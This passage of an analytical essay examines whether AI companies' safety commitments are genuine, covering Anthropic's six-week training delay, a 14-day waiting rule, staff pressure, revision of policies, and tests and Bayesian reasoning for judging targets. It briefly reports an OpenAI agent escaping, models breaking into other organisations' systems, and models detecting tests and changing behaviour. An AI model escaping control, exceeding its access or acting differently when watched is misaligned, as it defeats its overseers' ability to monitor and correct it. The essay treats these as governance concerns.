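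The dates also show that little of the delay had happened when Anthropic announced it. In October, the company decided to start a training run later than planned. It had not stopped one, despite NDTV's headline. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, the original start date can't have been earlier than 20 November. A longer delay would allow an earlier date, but even then more than half of the delay was still to come when Amodei published his essay.

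#### What it may have cost

Anthropic has given no estimate in dollars. If the next model would raise sales by a fifth, as in the earlier example of a two-month delay, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, or less if customers only postponed their purchases. Amodei measured the loss in time. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it is used, but in the meantime it can use the chips to serve customers or to improve models it has already pretrained. Its researchers can also continue to improve their methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the training runs lets unused improvements accumulate, which may produce a sudden jump when training starts. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example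 of normal progress, the same chips would achieve about 14% more after a six-week wait.

Scripps News reports that, besides waiting, Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up computing systems that would better protect its models' weights. If many of those people came from capability research, slowing that research could set Anthropic back more than the later start. The company has not said how many people it moved.

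#### Could anyone check it?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't audit the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new plans, and it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Schedules also slip for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Amodei stopped giving a date for Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had planned for that year, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule and the discussions about changing it to tell whether a delay was a sacrifice for safety or a routine slip.

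Amodei says Anthropic chose this delay to hold itself to a higher standard. He wrote that the company had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He did not publish the old schedule, so readers have to trust him. Still, there is some independent reason to believe that the plan changed. Even Tech Trenches was persuaded that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought that an employee would expose a pretended pause.

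METR's six embedded evaluators had broad access to Anthropic's internal systems from October, so they may have seen the November date, and Tech Trenches goes too far in claiming that nobody outside the company did. The evaluators could be especially useful here because they would only need to compare two schedules and ask the staff why they differed, not measure a danger or judge a model.

#### The share price on 30 November

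Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". The rise is weak evidence for that, mainly because investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month. If they thought it would hurt the company, they could have taken it into account before the shares began trading.

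Investors also had other reasons to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, mentions speculation about strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. By the last close before the essay, the shares had already risen 24% from a low of $73.85 on 25 November.

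It isn't clear how much of the rise the index change explains. The bank Berenberg estimated that funds tracking all the major indexes might buy more than $19 billion of the shares in their first month (Wang, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, 2026). Only part of that would have come on 30 November, when investors traded about 377 million shares, worth nearly $40 billion. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, so joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise (The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*, 2026).

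Investors had reacted differently in September, when Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days, Hindustan Times reports, as traders worried that developers would buy fewer chips. The index recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, and as traders grew enthusiastic about Meta's Muse assistant. Investors seem to have cared more about chip spending than about when any one model was released.

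### The 14-day waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Staff may immediately use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. He called the rule an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

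How much work developers lose during the 14-day wait depends on how much better each model is at research than the one before. If researchers work 10% faster with the new model, they could do in 14 days what takes 15.4 days with the old one, so they lose 1.4 days of work by waiting. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 14 days. The rule therefore delays research only slightly while models improve gradually, but much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

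It is also hard to check. Lifland says auditors would have to confirm that nobody in the company was using the restricted model for forbidden research, that staff weren't getting the same help from a publicly released model, and that the company had no chips the auditors didn't know about. They would also have to judge which projects counted as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to make that judgement but doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

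### Pressure from employees

A developer can't easily replace the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model, so those people can make demands that customers and campaigners can't. Their demands don't always favour caution, as the staff campaign to reinstate Altman showed.

OpenAI lost one of its best-known safety researchers when Leike resigned in May 2024, but his resignation didn't get his team the computing power he had asked for. Staff had more success with a narrower demand. When reporters revealed that month that former employees could lose their shares for criticising the company, OpenAI dropped the condition. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Google employees also asked for military limits like Anthropic's, but the company reportedly accepted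 much looser terms.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Another NDTV report said he had left before his equity vested, so he gave up money to say it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, names his resignation as a main reason anxiety about AI's dangers grew that week. Within days, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. The essay was long and he had probably been thinking about it for some time, so Coxon may have influenced its timing more than its argument.

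The best documented case of staff affecting a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the launch because its own researchers raised safety concerns. They objected to a particular model whose behaviour they had tested, and managers could address the objection by not releasing it. Coxon objected to the direction of the whole industry, and no single launch decision could have addressed that.

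### Why did developers slow down in the autumn?

Incidents best explain OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI said it paused because an agent had escaped, and it did so within days of the escape. Incidents explain Anthropic's six-week delay less well. Those that KTVU lists from July to September involved models getting into other organisations' systems, but Anthropic first said it was delaying to stop people from stealing its model. Its later emphasis on alignment fits the incidents better, since alignment concerns how a model behaves. Amodei denied that any incident caused the delay, but the summer's incidents may together have made the company more cautious.

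Expected legislation explains the announcement of the delay better than it explains the decision. Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, before the midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress, so the result can't have caused it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post was suspicious because the six-week delay would end at about the time the new Congress sat. In September, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that developers were calling for caution to win over investors before their listings and to prepare for a possible political shift after the elections. But in the same month President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so developers had little reason to expect strict federal limits soon.

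The companies' own priorities remain, and some of these are commercial. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a thief could use them to compete with it or to cause harm. A company preparing to sell shares would have wanted to protect its weights even if it didn't care about safety. The work on alignment is less obviously commercial, though customers also prefer a model that does what they ask. Nothing in Anthropic's safety policy is known to have required the delay, so its managers must have thought it worthwhile. Their stated reasons don't show how much of the benefit they expected to be commercial.

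They may also have thought they had unusually little to lose by delaying. Another reader of the LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley, suggested that Chinese developers had begun to fall behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy, and that safety problems had set OpenAI back about as long as Anthropic's own delay. If he is right, Anthropic gave up much less of its lead than it would have with its rivals training at full speed.

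## How can an outsider tell a genuine target from a nominal one?

Outsiders usually have to judge whether a safety target is genuine before keeping it becomes costly, or afterwards with only part of the evidence. Seven questions help:

- Was the target specific before the case arose?
- Did the company leave the target alone as its trigger came near?
- Did the company describe the target alike to investors, regulators and the public?
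- Did meeting the target cost something?
- Did the target have staff and a budget?
- Could someone with contrary incentives enforce it?
- Could outsiders observe a breach?

A company could pass any one of these tests without meaning to keep its target.

### What the company wrote, and when

If a company decides what its limit means only when a model is ready, it can choose a meaning that lets the model through. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes safety frameworks as commitments made beforehand. The EU's code of practice encourages this by requiring developers to include at least one risk tier for abilities that no current model has, and to estimate when their models will go beyond the highest tier.

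Even when a safety promise sounds specific, it is hard to show that a company has broken it if careful readers disagree about what it required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, in which Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if protections fell behind. Readers of *responsible scaling policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2026 rewrite, disagreed about whether such commitments had ever applied regardless of what rivals did. One thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception for rivals into a promise to delay "if needed", while another pointed to early discussion of escape clauses.

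A company can pass this test with a precise commitment that applies only in a situation that will never arise. Tech Trenches criticized an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

An outsider can learn the most about a target in the months before a model reaches it, because leaving a target unchanged is easy while every model is far below it. But a company can keep the wording and change how it measures the model, or avoid declaring that the model has reached the target. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic cited the temptation to do this as a reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A company that did this could keep its text unchanged for years and look more faithful to its commitments than one that revised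 its limits openly.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences can reveal which version it expects to act on. Some difference of emphasis is normal, since investors want growth and the public wants restraint, but a difference about what the company will do is more serious. When the versions conflict, the one that would hurt the company most if it were false deserves more weight, and that is usually the prospectus. Tech Trenches instead compared the law Amodei called for in public with the bill Anthropic had pitched to Congress, and trusted the bill more because it had become public only through a leak. A company can pass this test of consistency by telling every audience the same vague thing.

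### What the company gave up

A safety target that has never made a company give anything up may be genuine, but nobody has seen it constrain the company's decisions. Sacrifices are hard to use as a test because the company usually supplies the estimate of what it gave up. It can hold back a model that wasn't ready, blame an ordinary delay on safety, or drop a product it already expected to fail, and present any of these as a sacrifice for safety.

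Staff transfers are easier to count than lost sales. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports Amodei's rough figures for transfers around the six-week delay. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. Most came from the teams that train its models or run them for customers. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people could have been improving the next product, so moving them is a real sacrifice if the figures are right and the new work is what Anthropic says it is.

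Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its safety roadmap. Outsiders could then compare what the company spent with what it had promised. But Larkfield, the invented developer, could pass this test by hiring 50 safety researchers and still ignore everything they recommended.

### Who can see a breach, and who can act on it

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability. Others must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order a recall. Rost rates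 AI developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements compared. The ratings are one person's, but few people would dispute the contrast between an agency that can withdraw a product and a company that can excuse its own breaches.

One test of a safety target is whether the person or body enforcing it loses nothing when a release is delayed. A chief executive whose wealth depends on sales fails this test, and so does an auditor who needs the company's business next year. A company can appear to pass by giving an independent committee the power to stop a release while letting management control what information the committee receives.

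Even senior managers, directors and employees on other projects may not know whether their company follows its own safety framework, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. The paper recommends bringing in outside reviewers, partly because employees sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from their managers.

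The same paper sets out options from minimal to comprehensive, which show how a company could pass this test with little effort. In a minimal review, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts. The company announces that a review took place, but does not delay any release to wait for the result. In a comprehensive review, the firm works with technical experts who interview staff and inspect code and monitoring systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. After either review, the company could truthfully say that an independent party had reviewed its compliance.

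Neither review would establish whether the framework is strict enough, which requires a separate review. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game. Rost raises the newer problem that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An outsider could therefore watch a company carry out every promised test and still not learn how dangerous the model is.

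### When safety also pays

All seven tests examine conduct, and the same conduct can have different motives. A developer that wants to prevent catastrophes and one that cares only about profit might both protect their model weights because a thief could undercut them, train their models to follow instructions because customers like that, and publish a safety framework because it helps them recruit. Someone who saw only these decisions could not tell the two companies apart.

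Suppose two AI companies have the same biology safeguards, one to protect its profits and the other to prevent harm. A rival then relaxes its own safeguards, and customers start leaving both companies for the model that refuses fewer questions. If no law requires the safeguards, the first company drops them and the second keeps them. Outsiders can learn about a company's motive only from cases like this, in which the two motives lead to different decisions. The public also most needs to know what a company will do in these cases, since even a company that cares only about profit would keep a profitable safeguard.

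People have mostly argued over Anthropic's sincerity without pointing to decisions that an opportunist would have made differently. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", citing many years of weighing what companies say. A reporter's experience is some evidence, but Albergotti named no such decision.

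Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but still called its mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Sincere people can work for a company whose safety targets don't bind, for instance because other managers control the budget.

A visible sacrifice doesn't prove that a target is genuine either, because the company may expect to benefit from it later. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and media attention. If he is right, a company interested only in long-term profit would give up some revenue now to earn a reputation for responsibility. A sacrifice is stronger evidence if the company never announced it and outsiders discovered it years later from court records or former staff, because it can't have won the company any praise at the time.

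### How much one piece of evidence should count

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the target binds) / P(evidence if it does not).

Suppose 200 developers have the same safety target, but it binds only 100 of them. An observer who picks a developer at random has a 50% chance of picking one that the target binds. Suppose also that a developer has a 60% chance of delaying a model at some cost if the target binds it, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. On average, 60 of the bound developers and 30 of the others will delay. If the observer's developer is one of these 90, the probability that the target binds it is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%.

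Public statements are much weaker evidence than a costly delay. Suppose developers publicly declare their commitment to a target with probability 0.9 when it binds and 0.8 when it doesn't. Among 200 developers, half of them with binding targets, 170 would make the declaration, 90 from the first group and 80 from the second. A declaration would therefore raise an observer's belief that the target binds from 50% to only 53% (90 ÷ 170). Six such statements would move the observer as far as one costly delay, but only if they were independent of each other, which a company's statements rarely are.

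An outsider learns more when a developer declines to make the statement than when it makes it. Only 30 developers decline, 10 with binding targets and 20 with nominal ones, so a developer that declines has a 33% chance of having a binding target. Similarly, an outsider may learn more from one company's refusal to sign a common pledge than from its rivals' signatures.

These numbers are invented, and others would be reasonable. If a delay also helped the company commercially, more developers without a binding target would choose to delay. If their probability of delaying were 0.5 instead of 0.3, 110 developers would delay in all, and the observer's belief would rise only to 55%. Two people can therefore agree on the facts of a delay but disagree about what it proves, because they have different estimates of how often a developer without a binding target would also delay.

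### Five targets compared

The table applies the tests to five targets. For OpenAI's competitor clause, the target is the set of conditions the company must meet before it lowers its requirements.

| Test | Anthropic's original pause clause | Anthropic's current policy | OpenAI's competitor clause | White House Accord | Anthropic's six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific beforehand | Partly: tests for the next level, but later levels undefined | Partly: a detailed threshold, but "clear evidence" about rivals is a matter of judgement | Partly: OpenAI judges what adds meaningfully to risk | No: no threshold or deadline | No: neither the original date nor the standard for ending the delay was public |
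| Left alone near its trigger | No: Anthropic dropped it when a research threshold was hard to rule out | No: Anthropic raised the threshold in July 2026, when its models were close | Cannot be told | Cannot be told: it has no trigger | Cannot be told before January |
| Described alike to all | No: staff called it binding, but the company could revise it | Partly: Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, with no separate announcement found | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Partly: the public heard more about alignment than investors did |
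| Costly to meet | Cannot be told: Anthropic never had to pause | Cannot be told: neither duty to delay has applied | Cannot be told: no announced use | Cannot be told | Probably, but Anthropic gave no figure |
| Staff and budget | Partly: a responsible officer, but no published budget | Partly: funded projects, but no promised minimum | Cannot be told | Cannot be told: a control team of no stated size | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
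| Enforceable by someone with contrary incentives | No | Weakly: the trust can replace directors but can't order a delay | Partly: a committee of OpenAI's Foundation can stop a release | No | No: Anthropic decides when it ends |
| Breach visible to outsiders | Partly: they could see a release but not a training run | Partly: through risk reports and embedded evaluators | Partly: OpenAI must announce a change, but outsiders might miss a secret one | Hardly: auditors report to the company's board | Not to the public, though embedded evaluators could check |

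Adding up the answers would be misleading, because some tests matter more than others. Hardly any voluntary target has an enforcer whose incentives oppose the company's, so failing that test doesn't distinguish one company from another. Changing a target when it is about to apply is stronger evidence that it is nominal. Anthropic removed its original duty to pause when that duty was close to applying, which counts against the clause more than naming an officer counts in its favour.

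By contrast, Anthropic committed people and time to the six-week delay, although no earlier rule required it. The delay is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's managers wanted in November 2026 than of what they will do when a rival is ahead.

OpenAI's clause is hard to judge because it grants a permission, and a company that never uses a permission may be showing restraint or may never have had occasion to use it. OpenAI would also need to know what safeguards its rival had, and Homewood and colleagues note that independent reviews would be especially valuable for this.

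The Accord is only two months old, and its wording includes little that a signatory could breach. The first useful evidence would be a company holding back a model because an outside auditor had found a fault in its controls.

### Can a target imposed from outside be genuine?

Some writers count a target as genuine only if it would outlast the outside demand for it, and their reason is practical. A company that obeys only because it must will tend to do the minimum, look for gaps in the rule, and stop when the demand stops. One that shares the rule's purpose will also act on dangers that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, and AI is likely to present many of those.

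But an outside demand can outlast a developer's own convictions. Founders leave, change their minds or decide that the situation has changed. Anthropic chose its own pause pledge and dropped it in less than two and a half years, though no law or contract had lapsed. The state laws on frontier AI may be harder to escape. Zhang and colleagues point out that only Congress can generally override them, despite an executive order of December 2025. A developer whose managers lost all interest in safety would still have to publish a framework in California and follow it.

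How long an imposed target lasts depends on how long the outside demand for it lasts, while a sincere target depends on the people in charge. If each year there is a 10% chance that a legislature repeals an imposed target and a 20% chance that managers abandon a sincere, voluntary one, the imposed target has a 73% chance of surviving three years (0.9³) and the voluntary one has a 51% chance (0.8³). If the percentages were reversed, the voluntary target would be more likely to survive.

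People exposed to the danger care whether the safeguard is in place. By that standard, an imposed target is genuine if it binds the developer. It is also useful to ask whether the target would survive if the demand for it ended, but the answer is a forecast and should not be part of the definition. Otherwise, a safeguard could be called nominal while it was still stopping attacks.

The best evidence for that forecast is how a developer behaves where the demand doesn't apply. If Larkfield also let doctors approve its updates for a chain of clinics that had never asked for this, and paid for the delays, it would probably keep the practice after its hospital contract ended. OpenAI's pause over Astra is a real example, since the promise behind it was missing from the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. It is less clear, though, because the company was also under pressure to be careful after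 the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does revising a target show bad faith?

The best general defence of revision predates Anthropic's rewrite. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that research alone might take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI's risks. He thought companies should treat early commitments like the first version of a product, releasing them while still rough and improving them as faults appear. On this view, a framework that never changed would be a bad sign. He asked critics to focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revised it, and whether it listed its open questions and eventually resolved them.

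Karnofsky later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, so he has applied his own advice. Anthropic does well on his first measure, with eight revisions in under three years. But a company that wanted to escape its commitments would also revise them often, so the number of revisions can't show whether the company is learning or acting in bad faith.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but later came to agree with it. They saw three options for a company that would not keep its promise. It could pause anyway and fall behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception for reckless rivals, which would reward it for arguing that its own models added little danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought best. They don't mention keeping the promise and tightening the exception. They also admit they were less worried than others partly because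 they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

Their argument shows that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old rule, but not that it had a good reason for the change. Learning means discovering something the company didn't know when it set the target. Anthropic's doubts about its tests fit that description, because it had spent more than two years trying to run them. Competition fits less well, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, though it may have learned since then how little governments would do to restrain them.

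#### A procedure for honest revision

A company that expects to learn could adopt a procedure in advance that makes convenient changes harder than justified ones:

- It publishes the old and new wording together, with a reason for every change, including deletions. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why.
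- It lists its open questions, as Karnofsky recommended, and states what finding would lead it to loosen a target.
- It applies a looser target only to models whose training begins after the change. A stricter one can take effect at once.
- It asks someone who gains nothing from an earlier release to approve any loosening, and to decide whether a "clarification" is really a loosening.

Under the third rule, the April definition of a highly capable model would still have applied to the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, even though the company had just adopted a narrower definition. If the narrower definition was better, Anthropic could still have used it for the next model, and nobody would have had reason to suspect the timing.

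The rule could cause problems if a company found, just before testing a model, that a required test was useless or even dangerous to run. The independent approver could then grant an exception and publish the reason. A company could also loosen its targets years ahead, before any affected model began training, but it would have to defend the change without knowing which model it would help.

An outsider can also check whether a company's revisions mostly loosen its targets. A company that learns from experience should find that some limits were too strict and others too lax. If each revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen a target, the chance of eight in a row loosening one would be 1 in 256. Such a run is weaker evidence against a company that deliberately began with wide safety margins, as Anthropic did, because better tests would justify narrowing them. Anthropic's revisions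 have both tightened and loosened its targets, though most of those affecting its duty to delay have weakened that duty.

When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal in its roadmap, it moves the goal to a public archive with the original wording, the date it set the goal, the target date and the outcome. A similar archive for capability thresholds would let readers judge the timing of each change if it included the test results of the models that were approaching the threshold at the time.
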